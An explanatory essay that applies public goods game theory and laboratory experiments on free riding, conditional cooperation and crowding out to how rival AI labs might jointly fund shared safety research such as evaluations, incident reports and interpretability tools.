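# Funding shared AI safety research across rival labs: the evidence from public goods games

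## What a public goods game is and how rival labs fit it

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, hard to misuse and controllable by humans. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, do a good deal of this research, and much of what one lab learns would also help its competitors. Suppose five competing labs would all gain from a shared body of safety research. Each lab would do best if the other four paid for it.

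Economists study this kind of problem with the public goods game. Each player receives a sum of money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) introduces the field with a version in which four players have $5 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. A dollar put in the pot becomes two dollars, so each of the four players gets 50 cents. The giver therefore loses 50 cents on every dollar given, but if all four give everything, they each go home with $10 instead of $5.

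### Public goods, free riders and equilibrium

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. The entry also counts scientific ideas as public goods unless a patent protects them, and a published safety finding is an idea of that sort. A private company can produce a public good, because the definition does not depend on who provides it.

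A free rider benefits from the pot but gives nothing, or less than a fair share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three circumstances that encourage this: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, giving probably costs a member more than it brings back to that member, and one member's choice has little effect on the others' choices. A few members may contribute while the rest free ride, or everyone may hold back so that the good is never produced, leaving nothing to free ride on. In safety research, the second outcome would be easy to overlook because people don't notice the absence of a tool that was never built.

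An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. In a public goods game, an equilibrium can leave every player poorer than a different set of choices would.

### One round with five labs

The standard version of the game works out each player's earnings like this:

earnings = budget − own contribution + *m* × total contributions

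The marginal return, *m*, is the amount each player, including the giver, gets back from one unit put in the pot. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines it as the ratio of benefit to cost when a player moves one token from a private account to the group account. The game is a dilemma when *m* is below 1, so a giver gets back less than the unit given, and *m* times the number of players is above 1, so the group gets back more.

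Suppose five labs each have a safety budget of 100 units, and the marginal return is 0.4, so each unit put in the shared pot pays 0.4 to every lab, or 2 in all. (The 0.4 is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of any real lab's return.) If nobody gives, each lab keeps its 100. If all five give everything, the pot holds 500 and each lab earns 0.4 × 500 = 200. If one lab withholds its budget while the other four give everything, the pot holds 400 and pays each lab 160. The four givers end up with 160 each, and the fifth ends up with 260 because it also kept its 100.

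| Labs that give everything | Each giver earns | Each withholder earns | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 40 | 140 | 600 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 700 |
| 3 | 120 | 220 | 800 |
| 4 | 160 | 260 | 900 |
| 5 | 200 | – | 1,000 |

A lab that switches from giving to withholding moves from a giver's earnings in one row to a withholder's earnings in the row above. It always gains 60, because putting 100 units in the pot returns only 40 to the giver, whatever the other labs do. Giving a smaller amount also loses 0.6 per unit. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is each lab's best reply to anything the others might choose. The only equilibrium of a single round is the top row, where each lab earns 100, although full giving would double everyone's earnings.

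A lab does best when it alone withholds (260), followed by when every lab gives (200), when none gives (100) and when it alone gives (40). This is the same ranking as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, extended to many players.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, treated group size and marginal return separately because a larger group sometimes means a smaller return for each member. If a sixth lab joins and the research is a true public good, meaning the new lab's use takes nothing from the others, *m* stays at 0.4 and full giving would earn each lab 240. If six labs have to split what five split before, *m* falls to a third and full giving still earns each lab 200. A lab earns more by withholding in both cases, but full cooperation earns each lab more when the research is truly public.

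### What repetition changes

Labs set research budgets every year, and five companies that watch one another closely are very different from a crowd of strangers. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project fails without him, but that a thousand people never could. With few players and many rounds, one lab's choice this year can change what the others do next year, so a lab that withholds funding may lose contributions from the others later.

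Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe a rule, due to the economist James Friedman, that can sustain cooperation. Everyone gives until somebody withholds, and after that nobody gives again. Among the five labs, one that withholds gains 60 once but then earns 100 instead of 200 in every later round. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how many later rounds it expects. If the chance of another round is always 37.5%, the expected number of later rounds is 0.6, and the expected loss of 0.6 × 100 equals the gain. At any higher chance, a lab that values later earnings as much as present ones does better to keep giving, so long as the other four follow the rule.

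In general, the chance of another round has to be at least (1 − *m*) ÷ (*m* × (number of players − 1)), so it has to be higher when the return is lower. With five labs and an *m* of 0.25, it has to be at least 75%.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five things that make AI developers more likely to cooperate: trust that the others will cooperate, large shared gains if they do, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that defects alone, and heavy shared losses if everyone defects. Trust makes no difference in a single round of the five-lab game, because a lab that is certain the other four will give still earns 260 by withholding and only 200 by giving. When the game repeats, trust can decide whether a lab gives, because giving is worthwhile only for a lab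 that expects the others to give too.

Repetition also allows many other outcomes. It is still an equilibrium for no lab ever to give. Another equilibrium is for every lab to give half its budget and earn 150, which requires the same 37.5% chance of another round. Four labs can also keep giving everything while the fifth gives nothing. Each of the four earns 160 a round, which beats the 100 it would get if the arrangement collapsed, and none of them gains by stopping if another round is at least 50% likely. The fifth earns 260 a round. The "folk theorem" of the title is the general result that, if players are patient enough, almost any division that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose can be an equilibrium. The designer of a joint fund can therefore learn from the theory that cooperation is possible, but not which version of it the labs would settle into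 or whether it would be fair.

All of this depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If everybody knows that round ten is the last, nobody has a reason to give in round ten. Nothing done in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, so nobody gives in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Isaac and colleagues use this reasoning to identify zero giving as the equilibrium of a game with a fixed number of rounds. In theory, a joint fund with a published closing date has the same weakness. Fudenberg and Maskin offer a partial solution by proving that a small doubt about whether the other players are ordinary profit-seekers can be enough to support cooperation in a long game with a known end.

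Askell and colleagues raise a further concern, specific to AI, that fast enough progress may make responsible development more like a single round than a series. The incentive to cooperate would then shrink, because a lab that believes the next generation of models will settle the race has little reason to fear what its rivals might do afterward.

### From the game to the labs

The players are the labs, and five is a realistic number. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's non-profit safety body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each lab's budget is what it has available for safety, and it can spend whatever it does not share on work for its own use. A round is a budget year, or perhaps a generation of models.

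The pot is the research that every lab can use. Felstead's examples of what labs could share include jointly run tests, reports of incidents, methods and computing power. Three kinds of shared safety infrastructure are the main candidates for joint funding:

- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it would help someone cause serious harm.
- Incident databases collect reports of failures and near misses, so that one lab can learn from another's accident.
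- Interpretability tools let researchers inspect the computation inside a model and trace why it produces a given output.

The marginal return is the value a lab gets from one unit of shared work, whoever paid for it. This value comes from failures avoided or research the lab no longer has to duplicate. There are good theoretical reasons to put the marginal return below 1. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case in terms of free riding, since a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the whole benefit.

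Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related shortfall in a model where one AI provider supplies several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because it is not fully compensated for the value its safety work creates. But competition generally leads the firms it supplies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so rivalry does not always leave safety underfunded. Arguments of this kind support an *m* below 1 but don't establish its size, which will differ between kinds of work.

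The game fits the labs loosely in several places:

- Labs differ in size, and one that gets back more than it spends will pay for the research alone, a case that Blomquist and colleagues discuss for states under the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group".
- Labs can contribute staff time, computing power and code as well as money, which makes it hard for the others to tell how much anyone has given.
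- Research often pays off in jumps, and half a test suite may be worth nothing, so the good may have a threshold below which nobody gets any of it.
- The money a lab keeps does not buy purely private benefits, because advances in fields such as interpretability tend to spread to other developers in the end.
- Some safety work also makes models more capable, so a lab that fills the pot may be improving a competitor's product.
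- A lab may count a rival's gain as its own loss, although *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information on which Boeing and Airbus collaborate.
- A sixth player can raise the value of full giving in the game, whereas in the race model that UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, describes, each new entrant leads every firm to put more of its resources into speed and less into safety.
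- Players in the basic game cannot talk or sign contracts, and labs can, though Felstead warns that the fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter them.
- The public is not a player, yet many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so the amount of research that is best for the five labs may still be too little for everyone else.

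## Deciding whether a piece of safety work is a public good

The designer of a joint fund has to classify safety work piece by piece before deciding what to pay for, because "AI safety research" includes work that is a public good and work that isn't. In a single month, a lab might publish a set of test questions, lend two engineers to a partner and sell access to a monitoring tool. The published questions raise the same funding problem as the five-lab game. The engineers and the tool don't, because the lab decides who gets them and can ask for something in return.

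### Who can use it, and what is left afterwards

Whether a piece of safety work is a public good depends mostly on whether rivals can use it without paying and whether their use leaves less of it for others. Blomquist and colleagues use these two criteria to sort goods into the usual four types. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can keep others out and using it depletes it. Ocean fish are a common good because they also run out, but nobody can keep others from catching them. An academic journal is a club good because the publisher can exclude non-subscribers, but reading it doesn't use it up. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

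Funding is easy to design for club goods. If the five labs can keep non-payers out of a test suite, they can charge a membership fee. Whether they can is partly their own choice, because a suite they could put behind a password becomes a public good if they post it on an open website. Blomquist and colleagues expect exclusion from research findings to be temporary, so keeping a result secret mostly gives a lab a head start.

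Safety research requires computing power, money and skilled staff, which are scarce and easy to withhold, but any number of labs can use the same finding. A fund that pays for published findings therefore buys a public good. A fund that gives its members time on a shared computing cluster has to ration the hours, and the basic public goods game has no rule for rationing.

Labs may also hold back safety work that makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues say that labs can separate testing protocols, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms from capabilities. They say labs can't easily do this with reliability improvements or scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check directly). They warn that interpretability could enable more sophisticated and riskier applications, but later name interpretability tools among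 the things that can be "credibly separated" from capability work. A designer therefore has to assess the particular tool rather than rely on the name of its research field.

### What comes back to the lab that pays

In the five-lab game, each unit put in the pot returns 0.4 to every lab, and the contributor gets no more than the others. Real research often gives the lab that funds it an extra benefit. A lab that builds an interpretability tool can fit it to its own models, use it months before anyone else and keep the people who know how it works. The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed goods like this, in which one contribution produces both a shared and a private benefit.

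A lab's private return from a safety tool can change its decision to build it. If each unit spent on the tool returns 0.4 to every lab and another 0.3 to the builder alone, the builder gets back 0.7 and loses 0.3. If the private return is more than 0.6, the builder comes out ahead whatever the other labs do. A joint fund that pays for such a tool may be funding something that a lab would have built anyway.

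A lab can also gain enough from the shared part alone to justify contributing, as in Mancur Olson's "privileged group". Suppose one of the five labs has far more users than the others and gets back 1.2 from each unit in the pot, while the other four get 0.2 each. The large lab puts in its whole budget of 100 and ends with 120. The others put in nothing and also end with 120, since each keeps its 100 and collects 20. Olson noticed that small members tend to rely on large ones to contribute.

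Even then, the group may get too little research. The value of extra research usually falls as more of it gets done, and the large lab will stop when putting in one more unit would return exactly one unit to it. If the other labs' returns have fallen in the same proportion, that unit would still be worth about 1.67 units to the five labs together. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that when powerful states supply safety on their own terms, their uncoordinated decisions can still feed a race.

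### Do the labs already have reasons enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that safety brings a lab private rewards, and that these rewards spread good practice through what he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety techniques also spread because other companies can adopt them.

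Reputation is a private benefit attached to a public good. If it is worth more than 0.6 per unit given, the five labs no longer face a dilemma. Amodei doesn't estimate how large this benefit is, and he is describing the success of his own company's strategy, so his account is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is strong enough to remove the dilemma. He accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and says that the mechanism works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

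Labs probably gain much more reputation from some safety work than from other work. A published policy or a well-known research team can impress recruits, but an anonymous contribution to a shared database gives a lab little to show them, and a frank report of its own failure may put customers off. A pooled fund could weaken this reputational incentive by hiding who paid, which is a reason to name contributors and the work they supported.

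Tsoy makes the same distinction more precisely. In his model, several competing firms use one provider's AI model and bear the cost of accidents such as toxic output or unqualified advice. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety work, which makes every firm safer, and then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the AI model. Each firm can also add its own safety training, which helps only that firm, before it competes for customers.

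Competition encourages firms to do private safety work, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors. Tsoy's formulas include a measure of how similar the firms' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five firms and a similarity of 0.5, each firm gives a cut in its own costs about 2.3 times the weight that the industry as a whole would. The firms still invest slightly too little once consumers' gains from cheaper products are counted. The five firms invest more than is best for themselves and consumers together only when similarity is above about 0.59, and that comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

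Tsoy points out that when the provider does too little shared work, the firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't end up doing so when each negotiates its fee separately. A joint fund could raise the money.

So Amodei may well be right about safety work that a lab can show off or keep for itself, and Blomquist and colleagues about work that helps everyone equally. Tsoy's model doesn't show how far this applies to frontier labs, because it has a single provider rather than several competing ones and excludes catastrophic risks. Blomquist and colleagues also see a danger in their own framing, because a company that expects to have to share its advances may invest less in making them.

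### How separate efforts combine

In the basic public goods game, contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest individual effort determines how much of the good everyone gets, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when many people look for a cure and one success is enough. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and worse under the best-shot rule.

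Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds of public good in AI safety. Shared assessment standards need contributions from many parties. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, would be a best-shot good. Most real projects probably fall in between. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analyses these intermediate cases, in which a low or high effort counts for more than the others but doesn't determine the outcome alone.

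**A weakest-link experiment.** Nobody can free ride on the others when the lowest effort sets the result, as Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt explain, and experiments with two players bore out Hirshleifer's optimism. Larger groups did much worse in the experiment of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating, and earned in each round:

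earnings = $0.60 + $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Players had no incentive to cheat, because a player who dropped to 6 while the others stayed at 7 earned 10 cents less. Any effort level was an equilibrium if all the players chose it, and 7 was the best of these for everyone.

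Effort in the groups still fell. Players' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were at the lowest effort. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% were at the lowest effort within five rounds. Among fixed pairs playing for the original payoffs, however, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

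Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the other players would do. This uncertainty matters much more in larger groups. Suppose each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A player with one partner needs to be 50% confident in that person. If the others choose independently, a player with 14 partners needs to be about 95% confident in each, and a lab with four partners would need to be about 84% confident in each.

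Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* (2006) reviewed the experiments that followed. Other researchers reproduced the collapse in groups as small as six, which is worrying for a group of five labs. But many changes prevented it or made it less likely, including letting players send free messages, making the best outcome more valuable, and starting with a small, successful group and adding members slowly. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that such failures are probably the exception outside experiments. AI labs can talk to each other and know who their partners are, so the more hopeful results seem to be the better guide, provided each lab can see whether the others are doing their part.

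Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players moving one after the other. The economist David Levine gives the payoffs for the best-shot version in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* The second player saw the first player's contribution before choosing, and both received the benefit set by the larger contribution. The last two columns below are calculated for the case where only one player contributes.

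| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | Payer's gain after cost | Both players' gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 | $2.26 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 | $4.12 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 | $4.90 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 | $6.70 |

A player who has to pay alone earns the most by giving $3.28. The first player can anticipate this, so theory predicts that the first will give nothing and earn $3.70, while the second will give $3.28 and earn 42 cents. Levine reports that this is roughly what happened, and Harrison and Hirshleifer found the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule, as predicted. In 1992 Prasnikar and Roth repeated the best-shot game with players who kept the same position throughout. When players knew each other's payoffs, the first mover gave nothing in the last eight of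 ten rounds. When they knew only their own, one player usually still gave $3.28, but more than half the time that player was the first mover.

The table also helps resolve an apparent disagreement about AI. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, classed the technical problem of making advanced AI safe as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids. It thought that, without a race, some government would probably make a substantial attempt to provide such a good for its own sake. Hirshleifer's result is that such "best-shot" goods are the most underprovided. Both can be true, because somebody does pay in the experiment but stops at $3.28, when $6.50 would be best for the pair. For the labs, the corresponding risk is that one of them builds a tool to the standard it needs and nobody improves it for the others.

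### When outside money replaces the labs' own

A foundation or government may offer to pay for part of the work. If private givers respond by cutting their own contributions, economists call this crowding out.

Suppose a lab gains from funding a test suite until total spending reaches 60 units, after which another unit would return less than it costs. With no other funding, the lab spends 60. If a foundation puts in 25, the lab needs to spend only 35. The test suite is no bigger than before, and the foundation has in effect given the lab 25 units to spend on something else.

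Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a general result of this kind in 1986. If a government taxes people who are already giving and spends the money on the same good, they cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax, and the total stays the same. They do this because it returns them to the position they had already chosen. The result fails if the tax is larger than somebody's gift, because a gift can't fall below zero. It also fails if the money comes from people who weren't giving.

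Several other conditions matter for labs:

- Labs that give nothing have nothing to withdraw. In the single-round game with a return of 0.4, an outside grant of 100 adds the full 100 to the pot. Crowding out is a worry mainly where labs already pay.
- A lab that gives for reputation, or for early access to its own tool, can't get those benefits from somebody else's grant, so it has less reason to cut back.
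- Outside money adds more when it buys work that no lab would have funded.
- Under a weakest-link rule, help for the weakest member can draw out more effort from the rest. In van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, raising the lowest effort from 1 to 3 makes it worthwhile for everybody else to choose 3.
- Under a best-shot rule, a small grant can do harm. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's payoffs, if an outsider supplies a $1.64 version, no player gains by replacing it with the $3.28 version. The benefit to each player falls from $3.70 to $1.95.

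Tsoy's model has the same pattern. Each firm has a target level of safety and tops up what the provider supplies to reach it. More spending by the provider replaces the firm's own and leaves total safety unchanged until the firm spends nothing. After that, more spending by the provider raises total safety.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a rule instead of a grant, and shows that a developer's own safety spending can fall. If a regulator sets a weak minimum standard only for the companies that adapt a general-purpose AI model, the model's developer can cut its safety spending because it knows those companies will have to meet the standard. The final product may then be less safe than with no rule. Standards that bind both parties can avoid this. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer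 et al.'s simpler cost assumptions and the lack of direct competition between adapting firms in their model. Because the theoretical results conflict, a funder would do well to ask the labs what they spend now and make a grant conditional on their keeping it up.

### Three pieces of safety work, classified

The table applies these tests to one example of each kind of shared safety infrastructure. The dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and some would change under a different publication policy.

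| | Dangerous-capability test | Incident report | Interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals use it without paying? | Yes if the questions are public; no if a trusted body keeps them and runs the test | Yes once it circulates, because a lesson is hard to take back | Yes if the code is open, though using it well takes skilled staff and computing power |
| Does their use reduce its value? | It can: once questions leak into training data, a model may pass by having seen them | No, many labs can learn from the same accident | No for the code; yes for the time of the experts who support it |
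| What returns to the lab that pays? | A fair amount, since the lab needs to test its own models | Very little: the lab already knows what happened, and may lose customers by telling | A good deal: early use, a fit with its own models, and reputation |
| How do efforts combine? | Best shot for designing the test; weakest link for applying it, since one untested model can endanger everyone | They add up, because patterns emerge from many reports | Best shot for the main idea; they add up for maintenance and extensions |
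| Classification | Club good if the questions stay secret; otherwise a public good that wears out | Close to a pure public good, and the least likely to appear unprompted | Mixed good, which a lab may build alone but has less reason to maintain for others |

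## Forecasting what labs will give voluntarily

If a piece of safety work is a public good, as an incident report very nearly is, the designer of a joint fund has to estimate how much of it labs would pay for voluntarily. Standard theory predicts that players in a single-round public goods game will contribute nothing. In experiments, people start well above zero, but their contributions fall towards it over repeated rounds. The cause of this decline matters a great deal to a joint fund because some causes are easier to remove than others.

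### Where giving starts and how far it falls

When players choose only once, together they usually contribute 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, according to Ledyard. Some give everything, some give nothing and others give something in between. If the five labs behaved like these players, a first appeal would raise 200 to 300 of the possible 500 units.

Giving falls when the game is repeated. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott had groups of ten play without knowing which round would be the last. The groups earned about 50% of the maximum in the first round and 9% in the fifth. Giving collapsed even without a known final round, which in theory undermines cooperation, so leaving a fund's closing date open may not protect it.

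Andreoni's *Why free ride?* (1988) reports the experiment closest to the five-lab example. Economics students played in groups of five, and each received 50 tokens a round, with a marginal return of 0.5. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In the others, a computer reshuffled the players after every round, so nobody could expect to gain by building goodwill. Players learned their group's total contribution but not how much each member had given.

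| | Average gift, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Players giving nothing in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 24.1 | 18.4 | 5.8 | 70% |
| Reshuffled groups | 25.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 42.5% |

Economists had two explanations for the fall. Players might need a few rounds to learn that keeping their tokens pays best, or they might know this from the start and give early on to encourage the others to keep giving. The second explanation predicts more giving in fixed groups, but Andreoni found less. To test the first, he surprised one set of players after round ten by announcing ten more rounds. If players had learned not to give, giving should have stayed low. The average in the fixed groups instead returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round-one level, and six of the 15 players gave exactly what they had given in round one. The reshuffled players' average rose only from 9.9 to 14.5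 tokens, and two rounds later it had fallen to 5.3.

Relaunching a fund with a new budget cycle and a fresh appeal may therefore revive contributions for a while. Andreoni stopped play after three of the extra rounds, so his experiment doesn't show how long the revival would last.

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that fixed groups give more than reshuffled ones, the opposite of Andreoni's result. Her finding rests on far more data and is the better guide for five labs that will meet year after year. Players also gave more when the marginal return was higher, when they could communicate and when the instructions described the choice in positive terms. They gave less when they had unequal budgets, when they had taken part in such experiments before and when the experimenter first asked them what they expected the others to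 do. Labs have very unequal budgets and experienced negotiators, so a forecast for labs should probably be below the student average. It also seems unwise to open talks by asking each lab to predict its rivals' contributions.

### What a higher return or a larger group changes

Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas varied both the marginal return and the group size in a 1984 experiment, which Ledyard describes in detail. With a return of 0.3, groups of four gave 19% of their tokens on average over ten rounds, and groups of ten gave 33%. With a return of 0.75, the figures were 57% and 59%. Giving also barely fell at the higher return, from 60% in the first round to 57% in the tenth, while at the lower return it fell from 43% to 17%.

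The 0.4 assumed for the five labs is much closer to the low figure. A fund could try to raise the 0.4 by choosing work that every member needs and releasing tools that each lab can run on its own models without having to rebuild the tools.

A higher return may do little for a one-off appeal, though. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that people who made a single decision gave no more when the return was higher. Ledyard notes a similar oddity in the 1984 data, where first-round giving among experienced groups of ten was 46% at the low return and 44% at the high one. A good return may work mainly by keeping people contributing in later rounds.

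Experiments only partly support the view that larger groups do worse. Isaac and Walker found that they do when the marginal return falls as the group grows. When Isaac and colleagues held the return constant and tested groups of up to 100, the larger groups did at least as well. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome than groups of four and ten. Groups of 40 did not give as little as groups of four had given at 0.3 until the experimenters cut the return to 0.03. Most players in the large groups earned course credit instead of cash and had days to decide, but three cash sessions with 40 players produced similar results.

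Isaac and his co-authors suggest that people look for the smallest group of givers that would come out ahead even if no one else gave. The size of that group is 1 divided by the marginal return, rounded up. At a marginal return of 0.3, it takes four givers, who are easier to find among 40 people than among four. The five labs have a marginal return of 0.4, so it takes three, because two labs giving alone would lose money. An organiser should therefore try to sign up three labs together before approaching the others, and avoid announcing a fund with only one or two members.

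### Measuring who gives on condition that others do

A player who gives less in round five than in round one may have changed their mind about giving, or may simply expect less from the others. To separate the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, adapted a technique called the strategy method, in which players commit themselves in advance to a response for every situation they might face. The experiment went like this:

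1. Each student joined a group of four and received 20 tokens. The marginal return was 0.4, as in the five-lab example.
2. Each student chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do.
3. Each then filled in a table with 21 rows, stating what they would give if the other three gave 0 tokens on average, 1 token, 2 tokens and so on up to 20.
4. The throw of a die picked one student in each group. That student's table set their contribution, and the other three gave the amounts they had chosen in step 2.

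Suppose the other three give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the selected student has written 5 in the row for that average. The pot holds 23 tokens, and the student earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. The student would have earned 27.2 by writing zero. Every entry above zero can cost real money, so a player who cares only about earnings should write zero in every row. Because the students played just once, none could be giving to build a reputation.

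Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% entered zero in all 21 cases, giving nothing whatever the others gave. Another 14% matched the others up to around 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Most of the conditional cooperators tended to give somewhat less than the others. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and 12% of the group's entries were above the others' contribution.

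These shares have held up fairly well. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications covering more than 7,000 participants. The studies had not all used the same criteria to sort people into types, so Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was still frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. A fund should not count on finding a lab that will do so, unless the lab gains enough from the research to pay for it alone.

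The tables may slightly understate how cooperative people are. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) found that, for the same expectations of others, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated less under the strategy method than when everybody chose at once. The whole gap came from conditional cooperators who expected little cooperation from others. Fischbacher and Gächter's students likewise gave more in ordinary play than their own tables implied, especially in the early rounds.

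### Why giving unravels

Fischbacher and Gächter also had their students play ten ordinary rounds, in groups that changed every time, and paid them a little for correctly guessing what the others would give. Contributions started at about 8 of the 20 tokens and fell by roughly 0.64 tokens per round. The students only partly revised their guesses after each round, with each new guess roughly equal to 0.57 times the old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just given.

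The two economists then ran simulations to find out which part of this behaviour caused the fall. Simulated players who revised their guesses as the students did, but gave exactly what they guessed others would give, went on giving about 8 tokens, so growing pessimism alone did not explain the fall. When the simulated players followed the students' real tables, giving fell much as it had in the laboratory. It fell almost as fast when every simulated player had the same average table, with no free riders, and the two versions differed only towards the end. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that giving falls because most people give slightly less than they expect from others. Free riders speed up the fall but aren't necessary for it.

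Small shortfalls compound quickly. Suppose one of five labs never gives anything, and the other four each give 60 units in the first year. After that, each of the four gives 0.8 times its rivals' average contribution from the year before. In year two, that average is 45, because three rivals gave 60 and one gave nothing, so each of the four gives 0.8 × 45 = 36. Their contributions then keep falling by 40% a year.

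The last two columns below remove one cause of the decline at a time. They show what each contributing lab gives.

| Year | Four labs match at 0.8, fifth gives nothing | Four labs match in full, fifth gives nothing | All five labs match at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 25.3 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 24.6 |

The 0.8 is an assumption, but not a harsh one, since Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that an average student who expected the others to give 8 tokens gave about 6. In the example, the single free rider reduces giving slightly more than the under-matching does. The fund still shrinks every year if only one of the two is removed, and giving stays at 60 only if both are.

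The fifth lab also loses from the decline. It earns 196 in the first year, compared with 136 for each of the others, but only 112 in the fifth. If it had given 60 at the start and followed the same 0.8 rule, its cumulative earnings would have been lower through the sixth year and higher from the seventh onwards. A lab that expects the fund to be short-lived has little reason to consider those later gains.

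Most of the shortfall here comes from letting labs reset their contributions every year. If the four willing labs had each promised 60 a year for five years, the fund would have received 1,200 units instead of about 553. Each would have earned 136 a year, more than the 100 it would get with no fund, even with the fifth lab contributing nothing. A long pledge made at the start is therefore worth more than a larger one that members can revise after seeing what the others paid.

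### Do the players understand the game?

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West doubt that these experiments measure cooperation. In 2016 they had people play a public goods game with computers, so that no other person could benefit from a contribution. About half the players still behaved as conditional cooperators, roughly the share found in games between people. Players have no reason to be fair to a computer, so the biologists concluded that many had misunderstood the payoffs and were following the others' contributions because they didn't know what else to do.

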